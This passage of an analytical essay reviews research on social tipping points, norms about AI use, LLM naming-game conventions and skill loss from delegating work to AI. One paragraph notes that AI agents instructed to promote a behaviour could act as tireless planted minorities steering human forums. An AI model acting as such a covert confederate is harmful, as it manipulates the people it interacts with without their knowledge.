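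A new behaviour often needs encouragement from several people to spread, whereas a virus can spread through a single contact. The behaviour may be useful only if one's contacts adopt it too, or seem credible or respectable only once several of them have. Close-knit groups can help a behaviour take hold, because their members reinforce one another, but they can also keep a new one out. If people adopt a behaviour once 40 per cent of their contacts have, it cannot enter a group whose members each have more than 60 per cent of their contacts inside the group. A profession whose members deal mostly with one another could therefore keep a norm of human work after the firms around it had dropped theirs.

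### The experiment behind the 25 per cent figure

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority has to be to change an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and typed a name for a picture of a face, which stayed the same throughout. According to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), players gained 10 cents when their names matched and lost 10 cents when they did not, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw their partner's answer but did not know who the partner was or how many people were in the group. Nobody earned anything for group-wide agreement, yet every group soon settled on one name.

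The researchers' confederates, whom the other players could not identify, then began typing a different name and kept to it until the end. Each of the five trials had two groups, one in which confederates made up less than 25 per cent and one in which they made up between 25 and 31 per cent. The old name survived in all five groups with the smaller minority, where on average only 6 per cent of ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with the larger minority, most ordinary players switched. Between 72 and 100 per cent did so where the minority was 25 to 27 per cent, and all of them did at 31 per cent. In one trial, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that kept the old one.

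The threshold in this game lies between 21 per cent, the largest minority that failed, and 25 per cent, the smallest that succeeded. Ten groups are too few to place it more exactly, but a model helps to explain it. Each simulated player remembers the last 12 names heard from others and uses the most frequent one, a rule that correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the real players' choices. By chance, about 1 player in 1,500 will remember mostly the new name when the committed minority is 15 per cent, compared with about 1 in 70 when it is 25 per cent. These players switch to the new name, so others hear it more often. In a large population, this feedback becomes strong enough to replace the established name when the minority reaches 24.2 per cent.

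Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. In their model, it depends heavily on how much players remember. Players who remember 100 names can hold out until the minority reaches 40 per cent, but if they remember only four, a minority of a little over 10 per cent may be enough. A minority below the threshold would still displace the old name eventually, but only after an extremely long time.

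### What moves the threshold

The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, but people usually prefer one side of a norm. Centola and colleagues extend the model by making a match on the old name worth r times as much as a match on the new one. A player then switches only when the share of new names in memory exceeds r/(1 + r), which is a half if r is 1 and two thirds if r is 2.

The critical share for a large population follows from a short calculation. Let C be the share of committed people, q the chance of hearing the new name in an encounter, and f(q) the probability that the new name wins in a memory of 12. Then

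q = C + (1 − C)f(q).

When C is small, this equation has a solution at a low value of q, where the old name survives. That solution disappears once C exceeds the largest value of (q − f(q))/(1 − f(q)).

| Value of the old name relative to the new | New names needed in a memory of 12 | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, or 4 and a coin toss | 10% |
| 1 | 7, or 6 and a coin toss | 24% |
| 1.1 | 7 | 29% |
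| 2 | 9, or 8 and a coin toss | 43% |
| 3 | 10, or 9 and a coin toss | 53% |

The first two rows agree with the published simulations. Centola and colleagues conclude that a bias towards the old convention requires only a marginally larger minority, which is true when the bias is slight. But if people value the old convention twice as much as the new one, the minority has to be nearly twice as large, and if they value it three times as much, the group seeking change has to be a majority.

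Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested the conflict between preference and conformity without confederates. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 small societies, nearly all of 20 people. In each period everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then preferences switched at random, one person at a time, until everyone earned more from green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty that rose with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first to switch to green lost the most.

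Let b be the net benefit of choosing the colour one prefers, p the largest possible penalty, and f the share of people who have switched to green. Someone who stays with blue saves an expected p(1 − 2f) in penalties. Setting this equal to b gives the tipping threshold

f = 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

Above this share, even people who think their choice influences nobody gain by switching. Others switch sooner because they hope to speed up the change. A person who expects to bring it forward by γ periods has a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. That person will go first only if the threshold is zero or less, which means γ must be at least p/b − 1.

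This explains why small differences in incentives can have large effects. In the basic version of the model, γ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In a society of 20, about 6 people are then willing to go first if the tipping threshold is 30 per cent, about 2 if it is 35 per cent, and practically none if it is 43 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore predicted that societies would abandon the old norm if the threshold was below 35 per cent and keep it if the threshold was much higher.

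The prediction was correct in 96 per cent of the societies. This is strong evidence for the model, although the researchers had set b and p themselves, and nobody knows these values for a real norm. When participants could choose the penalty, they set it too high and so preserved a norm that had become bad for everyone. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others did.

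The 25 per cent threshold in the naming game is a share of people who never give in, while Andreoni and colleagues' thresholds count people who are free to switch back, so reviews that combine such figures need a common measure. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues use the share of adopters when adoption is accelerating fastest. They collected 86 results from models and empirical studies, and in 59 of them a minority's behaviour spread to the majority. The average threshold in these cases was 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical studies. They give 10 to 43 per cent as the range in which tipping is possible.

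Every S-shaped curve has a point of fastest acceleration, whether or not it has a threshold. The earlier growth curve without a threshold, dx/dt = x(1 − x), accelerates fastest at x = 0.21. The average over all 86 results, including those where the majority never switched, is also 21 per cent, though that may be a coincidence. The measure also misses the threshold of 0.3 in the other earlier equation, which accelerates fastest at about 0.56. The range of 10 to 43 per cent is therefore useful for knowing when adoption tends to take off, but it is weaker evidence of how many committed people it takes to start a cascade.

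Other estimates fall far outside this range. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of English and Spanish in which minorities of 0.3 per cent changed linguistic norms. The paper offers an explanation with a model in which people can know two names at once. Even when a group could agree on one name, its members drop the other only with probability β. On a network of contacts among 327 people at a French high school, with β at about a third, a single committed person converted everyone in 95 per cent of runs. When people always dropped the other name after agreeing, that person made no headway. Reluctance to drop the old name helped the new one spread, because people who knew both kept passing on the new one.

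### Names and norms that people care about

Changing a norm that people care about is very different from naming a face for 10 cents. Research Live's *Tip the balance* quotes Centola as saying that offices can eliminate sexism from their culture "if only a few more people join the cause". The experiment cannot support so broad a claim. Its players lost only a few cents by switching, and none of them thought the old name morally right or owed their position to it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) distinguishes conventions, which coordination alone can sustain, from norms, which sanctions or the threat of them reinforce. Its simulations deliberately leave sanctions out.

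The best reply is to defend the mechanism without insisting on the number. Many people follow norms partly because they expect others to punish deviation, and in this respect their situation is like the game. Andreoni and colleagues' experiment had penalties for deviation and a history of conformity, and the outcomes still followed the threshold model. The calculation with unequal preferences also yields a threshold, though a higher one. But the reply works only for norms that people follow because of others. People who would behave the same way unobserved do not respond to a cascade, and a population made up of them has no tipping point. So whether a norm about AI could tip depends on how many people would keep to it in private.

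### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports naming games played by groups of 24 or 48 copies of a language model instead of people. In the tests of committed minorities, the copies chose between the letters Q and M, earned points for matching and had a memory of their last three or five rounds. Groups could settle on a shared letter without guidance, and their choices were skewed toward particular letters. Copies of Llama 3.1 showed no significant preference on their first move, yet all 40 of their groups settled on M. The number of committed copies needed to overturn an established letter varied with the model and often with the letter.

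| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed copies. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

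In these groups any copy could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues instead placed agents on networks in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026). They used choice rules extracted earlier from four language models. These rules give the probability of each word for every possible memory, so they could simulate populations of 10,000 agents or more without querying the models each time. The agents chose between words in eleven pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young".

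On the most uneven network, about half of the agents had four or five connections, while a few had up to 100. The median committed share needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions. On a more even network, the figures were 6, 13 and 15 per cent. Passaro and colleagues found no condition in which this order was reversed. The share needed varied widely around these medians. Some conventions collapsed with no committed agents, and in 27 cases it took 95 per cent or more to overturn one.

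These results are compatible with the advice of Everall and colleagues to avoid relying on highly connected people, or hubs, who receive so much information that they are hard to win over to a new behaviour. That advice concerns persuading hubs, whereas Passaro and colleagues placed agents at the hubs who were committed from the start, so nobody had to convert them. For the same reason, the dominant software supplier mentioned earlier can promote a norm about AI with less effort than a campaigner who first has to persuade the supplier.

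Such experiments show that nearly the same game can have very different thresholds depending on who plays it, which is another reason not to assume that the 25 per cent found in the laboratory applies in an office. They cannot show where the threshold lies for people, and Ashery and colleagues do not treat their models as stand-ins for human participants. The network study also raises a question that Centola and colleagues' experiment could not answer, because their players all had equal chances of meeting one another.

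The experiments apply more directly to people who share a forum or workplace with AI agents. A committed minority is normally hard to assemble because its members must resist pressure from everyone else. An AI agent instructed to promote one behaviour can do so indefinitely for little money. Centola and colleagues already worried about governments and organisations planting confederates online, and cited paid commentators in China. Ashery and colleagues list mixed groups of people and language models as a subject for future work.

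### Disclosure and labels for human-made work

None of these experiments involved a norm about using AI, so we have to infer the direction of a cascade from people's incentives. In a hypothetical office where employees write 60 per cent of reports with AI and readers trust those reports less, one possible norm is that people who use AI disclose it. Another is that people who write without AI label their work as human-made. The norms sound similar, but as more people comply, the two norms have opposite effects on those who have not yet complied.

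| Share who comply | Chance that a report without a disclosure involved AI | Chance that a report without a human-made label involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 43% | 75% |
| 90% | 13% | 94% |

When more AI users disclose their use, readers become more confident that a report without a disclosure is human work, which benefits the users who stay silent. Each disclosure therefore weakens the incentive for others to disclose, and this balancing feedback causes disclosure to stall. There is also a reinforcing loop, because an admission attracts less attention when everyone makes one. The reinforcing loop could prevail if readers withdrew only a little trust from users who disclosed, or usually caught those who concealed their use. A legal duty to disclose would help by making silence risky.

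Honest labels reverse the feedback, because each one makes unlabelled work look more suspect and gives the remaining human authors more reason to label theirs. But AI users have the same reason to label their work as human. If 90 per cent of human authors and 10 per cent of AI users apply the label, 86 per cent of labelled reports are human work. That share falls to 55 per cent if half of the AI users apply it, and to 40 per cent if 90 per cent do, the same as with no labels. False labels make honest labelling less worthwhile, so the same kind of feedback that built up a labelling norm can also undo it.

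Independent checks could prevent this, but they cost money. If the cost of a certification scheme is mostly fixed, each remaining human author pays more as others turn to AI, just as the cost per trainee rose in the earlier training programme example. Even a trustworthy label protects human work only if enough buyers prefer that work at its price. The label also doesn't show whether the person had any real influence on the result.

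### Disapproval of AI users and pressure to use AI

Disapproval of colleagues who use AI is the closest match to the norm that Andreoni and colleagues studied, because users face a penalty that shrinks as their number grows. Suppose that a lone user loses goodwill worth 50 a week and that AI saves the user work worth 10. The formula puts the tipping threshold at 40 per cent. If AI improves until it saves 20, the threshold drops to 30 per cent, a level at which the model predicted that the experimental societies would abandon their norm. Once it saves 50, the threshold is zero and everyone gains by using AI, whatever colleagues think. A norm against AI can therefore collapse because the tool improves, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

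After the collapse, the penalty falls on those who do not use AI. In the example with a saving of 20, the share of non-users would have to climb back to 70 per cent before the rest had a reason to stop using AI. Workers can also face pressure to use AI without anyone disapproving of those who don't. If AI raises a worker's output by 20 per cent and managers compare everyone with the average, a non-user falls short by 2 per cent when a tenth of colleagues use AI and by 15 per cent when nine tenths do. Each new user raises the average, which adds to the pressure on the others to delegate work to AI.

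Disapproval also gives people a reason to hide their use, which can create a hidden majority of the kind Kuran described. If 60 per cent of employees use AI but only one user in ten admits it, colleagues see a rate of 6 per cent. The norm against AI looks secure, though actual use is twice the threshold of 30 per cent. A rule that made everyone disclose their use would reveal this and could bring the norm down, so a rule meant to protect human work might speed up its replacement. Where people overestimate how many of their colleagues use AI, the same rule would strengthen the norm. An employer or professional body could use an anonymous survey to compare actual use with what employees believe before introducing the rule.

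People who refuse on principle to use AI are a committed minority on the side of the old norm, but in the naming model they do little to protect it. If 10 per cent of the population never abandon the old name, the share of committed people needed to overturn it rises from 24.2 to about 25.5 per cent. With 25 per cent refusers, it rises to about 28.6 per cent. The effect is small because, before the cascade, everyone else behaves just as the refusers do. Refusers matter more afterwards, when they become the minority that could reverse the change. But by then their colleagues would have come to value what AI does for them. If those colleagues preferred working with AI by two to one, refusers would have to make up 43 per cent of the workforce to restore the old norm.

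## Loss of skill when people delegate work to AI

A workforce that wants to take work back from AI needs people who can still do it. Delegation can erode that ability, because many skills fade without practice. As someone gets worse at a task they delegate, the AI system looks better by comparison, which gives them a reason to delegate more. Eliav (2026) calls this cycle the Delegation Feedback Loop and proposes it as a hypothesis in *The Cognitive Divergence*, which has not been peer reviewed.

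The loop can stop at any step. People may keep practising while they delegate, some skills survive years of disuse, and a person who notices a skill slipping may decide to practise more. Delegation may cause experts to forget a skill and keep beginners from ever learning it. A profession that stops producing new experts eventually has nobody to teach the skill.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

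In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han turn the loop into two equations. H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, which the earlier equation called x:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

In the first equation, skill H grows through learning and shrinks through forgetting. People learn at rate α, but only from the share of tasks they still do, 1 − D. The factor H + ε makes learning faster for people who already have some skill, and the small constant ε allows someone with no skill to start again. The factor 1 − H slows learning near mastery. People lose skill at rate β, in proportion to the share of tasks they delegate, D.

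In the second equation, K is AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ is how strongly they respond to this difference. The δ term is social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

The system has two stable states: full skill with no delegation (H = 1, D = 0) and no skill with complete delegation (H = 0, D = 1). Full skill is stable only while AI is worse than a fully skilled person (K < 1). A saddle point lies between the two states, attracting the system from some directions and repelling it in others. A boundary through this point separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to no skill.

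For example, with α = 0.1, β = 0.05, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and K = 0.8, the saddle lies near H = 0.85 and D = 0.24. At that point people learn as fast as they forget. AI is slightly worse than they are, which discourages delegation as much as social pressure encourages it. If they delegate a little more, skill declines and delegation rises until they have lost the skill altogether. If they delegate a little less, they return to full skill and stop delegating.

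The amount of delegation that people can survive depends on how skilled they are when it begins.

| Skill H | Delegation D above which skill collapses |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 |

Experts can delegate a third of their work and recover their skill, while people with a skill of 0.6 cannot safely delegate even a tenth. So the same office policy on AI could be harmless for senior staff but badly damage trainees' skills.

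Better AI lowers the share of work that people can safely delegate. If K rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the safe limit for people with a skill of 0.8 drops from 0.20 to 0.08. A group that delegates a tenth of its work would regain full skill under the weaker AI but lose all its skill under the stronger one. Once K reaches 1, there is no safe limit, and any delegation grows unless a rule or a cost that the model leaves out limits it.

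### How long relearning takes

Park, Kim and Han describe the loss as practically irreversible. They write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. In their supplement, regaining half of full skill from zero takes about 2,000 units of time when α is 0.05 and ε is 0.01.

Under the paper's own equation, skill climbs from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 units if people stop delegating altogether. The much longer figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), which ignores how learning speeds up as skill returns. A sensitivity analysis elsewhere in the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. Losing 99 per cent of a skill under complete delegation takes about 154 units at the paper's baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, so in this model relearning is, if anything, quicker than forgetting. Making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the recovery time.

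The hysteresis in the model therefore comes mainly from the decision to delegate. Someone with no skill performs worse than almost any AI system, so they will delegate again as soon as the rules allow it. In the worked case, a kick in the form of a complete ban on AI would have to last about 51 time units before people could resume delegating a tenth of their work without sliding back. Relearning in practice could be slower, because the model treats ε as a constant, whereas in a real profession the teachers retire and the training courses close.

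### The threshold at an AI capability of 0.85

The paper's best-known claim is that human skill collapses abruptly when AI capability reaches about 0.85. This comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation in how their skill and delegation change. Average skill at the end falls most steeply near that value. Without random variation, the equations have their threshold at K = 1. Park, Kim and Han attribute the difference to chance fluctuations that push people across the boundary early, but one section of the supplement reports a threshold of 0.85 for both versions.

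Where people start probably matters too. Everyone in the simulation begins with a skill of about 0.8 and delegates about a tenth of their tasks. In the worked case above, that starting point crosses the boundary when K passes about 0.88, without any randomness. People who began with more skill or less delegation would cross later. A single capability threshold therefore leaves out how skilled the AI's users are and how much they already delegate.

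It is also hard to place real AI systems on this scale. Park, Kim and Han divide each model's score by an expert's score on four tests (general knowledge, coding, medical licensing and the bar exam) and average the results. GPT-4 scores 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 scores 0.96 in April 2025. They call these values upper bounds because tests can overstate competence at work, and note that a less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its average to 0.83. The simulation's steps do not represent a fixed length of time, so the lack of an obvious collapse since 2023 does not refute the model. But a threshold that AI may have crossed more than three years ago does little to help people decide when to act.

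The model's link to data is thin. For each of four fields, Park, Kim and Han take one observed loss and calculate the forgetting rate that would produce it:

β = −ln(1 − loss)/time.

For instance, a loss of 21 per cent in 12 weeks gives a decay rate of 0.02 a week. Any curve with one adjustable rate can pass through one point, so the fit doesn't test the formula. The formula also omits the learning term, and without that term the model has no saddle and no second stable state. Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

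Park, Kim and Han also fit the skill equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school test, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for 95 per cent of the variation with three parameters, but pupils can have internet access without delegating any mathematics to it, and much else changed in schools over those two decades. They concede that the data cannot establish a cause. The equation also needs a starting score for each country, which the count of three parameters appears to omit. Adding these 15 parameters would raise the model's BIC (a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better) from 521 to about 590, compared with 541 and 547 for the two simpler models it supposedly beats.

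### Students who practised with a chatbot

Bastani and colleagues ran one of the experiments behind those decay rates, with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised with GPT Base, which was similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

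PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that during practice, GPT Base users scored 48 per cent higher than the control group and GPT Tutor users 127 per cent higher. On an exam without AI, GPT Base users scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, and GPT Tutor users scored about the same. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* attributes the lower exam scores to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch" in practice. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have overestimated how much both helped students learn.

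This is good evidence that a tool's design affects learning, because the experiment had a control group and both tools used similar technology. It is weaker evidence of forgetting. The students were still learning the material, so the 17 per cent measures what they failed to learn. The model treats it as a loss of existing skill, which is questionable. Park, Kim and Han also cite the GPT Tutor group as students who "recovered fully", but that group matched the control group on the exam, so it had no deficit to recover from.

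### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

Doctors with decades of experience provide a better test of whether experts lose their skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

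*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts.

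The 21 per cent relative decline that Budzyń and colleagues observed is surprising if one expects practice to preserve skill, because the endoscopists still did about 47 per cent of their examinations without AI. AI was switched on or off according to the date. Excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, as the analysis did, they performed 734 examinations with AI and 648 without. Park, Kim and Han treat the same three months as continuous AI use. Restoring their learning term, with the learning rate of 1 that they assume and the forgetting rate they calculate, gives a predicted loss of about 2 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent observed.

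So either endoscopists lose this skill in a way the model does not capture, or something other than AI caused part of the drop. Habits of attention could change faster than knowledge fades. Eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when AI is on, and this habit could carry over to days when it is off. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists season, changes in the mix of patients and other trends over time as possible explanations. Patients examined after AI was introduced were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after statistical adjustment. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In a published reply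 to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as hypothesis-generating.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. Of 5,013 examinations, they counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
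|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because when Budzyń and colleagues measured the doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days.

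That is possible, but the Norwegian trial cannot show a recovery, because it did not test unaided skill during the period with AI. The endoscopists may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any. The more experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. The less experienced ones gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last periods, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. For the experienced group, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the one in Poland.

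Other evidence points against a lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues saw no decline in unaided detection over three years, though again doctors may improve over time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations, but it included only six endoscopists. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a temporary fall in unaided performance plausible but do not support a collapse.

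### Pilots in an older simulator study

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills were largely intact, although only two said they sometimes flew with all the automation off. They did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the descent, the approach and the climb away from the runway with no significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. When the researchers secretly blocked the airspeed sensors and turned off the system that reports such failures,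 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during automated flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills by closely following what the automation does. The study covered only 16 pilots in one session, so the result could equally mean that inattentive pilots are worse at navigation for other reasons.

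The study had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it could not measure how much skill any of them had lost. Park, Kim and Han nevertheless report a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent decline in skill over 20 years. They cite a companion paper by Casner and Schooler, which came from the same simulator sessions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But the 38 and 44 per cent in Park, Kim and Han's text match the six and seven pilots out of 16 who failed the two tasks above. The larger study *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. It tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training.

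To measure whether people recover a skill, a study needs to test them without AI before they start delegating, during the period when they delegate, and some time after they stop. None of the main studies includes all three tests.

| Study | Before delegation | During the period of use | Some time after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Control group instead | Yes | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
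| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Casner and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

There is even less evidence that losing skill leads people to delegate more, which would complete the feedback loop. These studies did not follow people who had lost skill to see whether they then delegated more. Park, Kim and Han point out that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI coding assistant's suggestions, but that compares different people at one time. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI may not know it, and so may not delegate more in response.

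### Lock-in without forgetting

People can become stuck with AI even if their skills stay the same. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the choice between checking an AI system's output and accepting it unchecked. Users settle into whatever habit works well enough for them and change it when they run into too many errors. When users don't communicate and no institution sets standards, these habits create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is individually best and all end up worse off. Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in. It weakens standards of shared knowledge, and Hila's remedy is to make people answerable to one another through norms and institutions.

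A small example shows how this differs from the skill model. Suppose ten colleagues rely on the same body of documents. Checking a document takes 3 units of effort and gives each of the ten a benefit worth 0.5 units. Whoever checks loses 2.5 units overall, so nobody does, although everyone would gain 2 if each person checked one document. The outcome is the same however many people check at first, so there is no threshold and therefore no tipping point in the strict sense.

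A social norm can create a tipping point. If colleagues who check think less of those who do not, and this lowers a non-checker's payoff by 4 times the share of colleagues who check, then checking is worthwhile once more than 62.5 per cent of them do it. The habit sustains itself above that share and dies out below it. Introducing such a norm gives a threshold to a system that had none, which is the kind of shift Farmer and colleagues asked about. Resuming checking requires no relearning, so a group that has stopped could start again within days if an employer or professional body changed the incentives. If people have also lost the ability to recognise errors, better incentives would not be enough.

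Economic incentives can also weaken skills. In Banerjee and Singh's model, described earlier, improving a person's skill brings less benefit once the organisation usually chooses AI, so reliance on AI reduces learning even among people who forget nothing.

### Required unaided practice

One response is to require people to do part of their work without AI. Park, Kim and Han simulated such a rule at an AI capability of 0.9. When people did 20 per cent of tasks unaided, skill settled at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule. The paper describes this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but 0.305 is well below 0.5, the level it marks as resilient. Only the strictest rule they tried, 40 per cent, exceeded that level, with a skill of 0.528. In a related simulation, skill was 0.346 when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it was always available.

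How much practice people need depends on how fast they forget relative to how fast they learn. If a rule fixes the unaided share at p and people delegate everything else, the first equation (ignoring ε) puts skill at

H = 1 − (β/α)(1 − p)/p,

or at zero if the result is negative.

| Unaided share p | Skill if people forget half as fast as they learn | Skill if they forget a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|
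| 20% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The 20 per cent rule is useless in one case and quite effective in the other. The studies above do not measure both rates for any profession, so there is no empirical basis yet for choosing 20 per cent over another figure.

A practice rule is a shift, and its strictness determines whether it can be repealed without losing the skill it preserved. In the earlier worked example, experts who may delegate at most 30 per cent of their work stay below the limit of 36 per cent, and delegation then declines without further pressure. A rule that allows them to delegate 80 per cent leaves them far above the limit, and they would lose whatever skill it had preserved once it was repealed.

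Aviation has the longest experience with this problem, but its rules are weaker than comparisons with AI sometimes suggest. Casner and colleagues note that American pilots may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity. But airline pilots fly regularly, so this rule does not stop them from leaving the work to automation. Park, Kim and Han cite two safety notices from the US Federal Aviation Administration as a mandatory practice policy in effect, but the notices, as they describe them, only recommend more manual flying. Inside Science reports that some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally.

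Studies of pilots give mixed evidence on whether practice preserves skill. The group differences in *Flying the Needles* are consistent with practice keeping manual flying accurate, but pilots of different ranks and fleets also differ in other ways. Casner and colleagues found no significant relation between recent manual practice and how well pilots kept to their course, speed and altitude. Pilots whose airlines had them practise instrument failures handled the failures in the simulator no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one. They recommend practice in navigation and diagnosis specifically. People could therefore satisfy a rule that counts only hours without AI by spending those hours on skills they would have kept anyway.

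Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors regularly work with AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be audited separately. Their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study it answers. They object to the word deskilling, arguing that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors can turn their attention to other parts, such as inspecting the blind spots of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions do not preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. Park, Kim and Han tested a version of this argument by adding a second skill to their model. Moving effort to the second skill raised total skill slightly, but only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other.

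Practising without AI on real patients can also mean missing adenomas. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, though several studies of routine practice found no benefit. If the trials are right, switching AI off for a fifth of 1,000 patients would leave adenomas undetected in about 16 more patients. Even if this practice fully prevented the 6-point loss seen in Poland, on detection alone it would be worthwhile only if AI were otherwise unavailable for more than about 27 per cent of examinations, because the loss matters only when AI is unavailable.

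That is far more downtime than any hospital would tolerate, so average results are a poor argument for requiring doctors to practice on patients without AI. A better argument is that doctors who can find adenomas themselves can notice when the AI is wrong and take over if necessary. Simulators and recorded examinations could preserve that ability without withholding AI from anyone, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain comparable skills in pilots.

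## Laws that make later laws easier

A rule that made doctors regularly work without AI would protect their skills only as long as legislators kept it in place. How long it lasted would depend partly on what political scientists call policy feedback, the way a policy changes who has a stake in its future and how much power they have to defend or attack it.

A rule can reinforce itself by creating beneficiaries who would lose if it were repealed, as pensioners would if a government abolished pensions. It can set up a body whose job is to press for further action. It can also give other governments a model, or a reason to follow, since companies that already comply in one country often want their competitors abroad to face the same costs. But rules also create losers who organise against them, an official body can report that enough has been done, and a failed law can discourage other governments.

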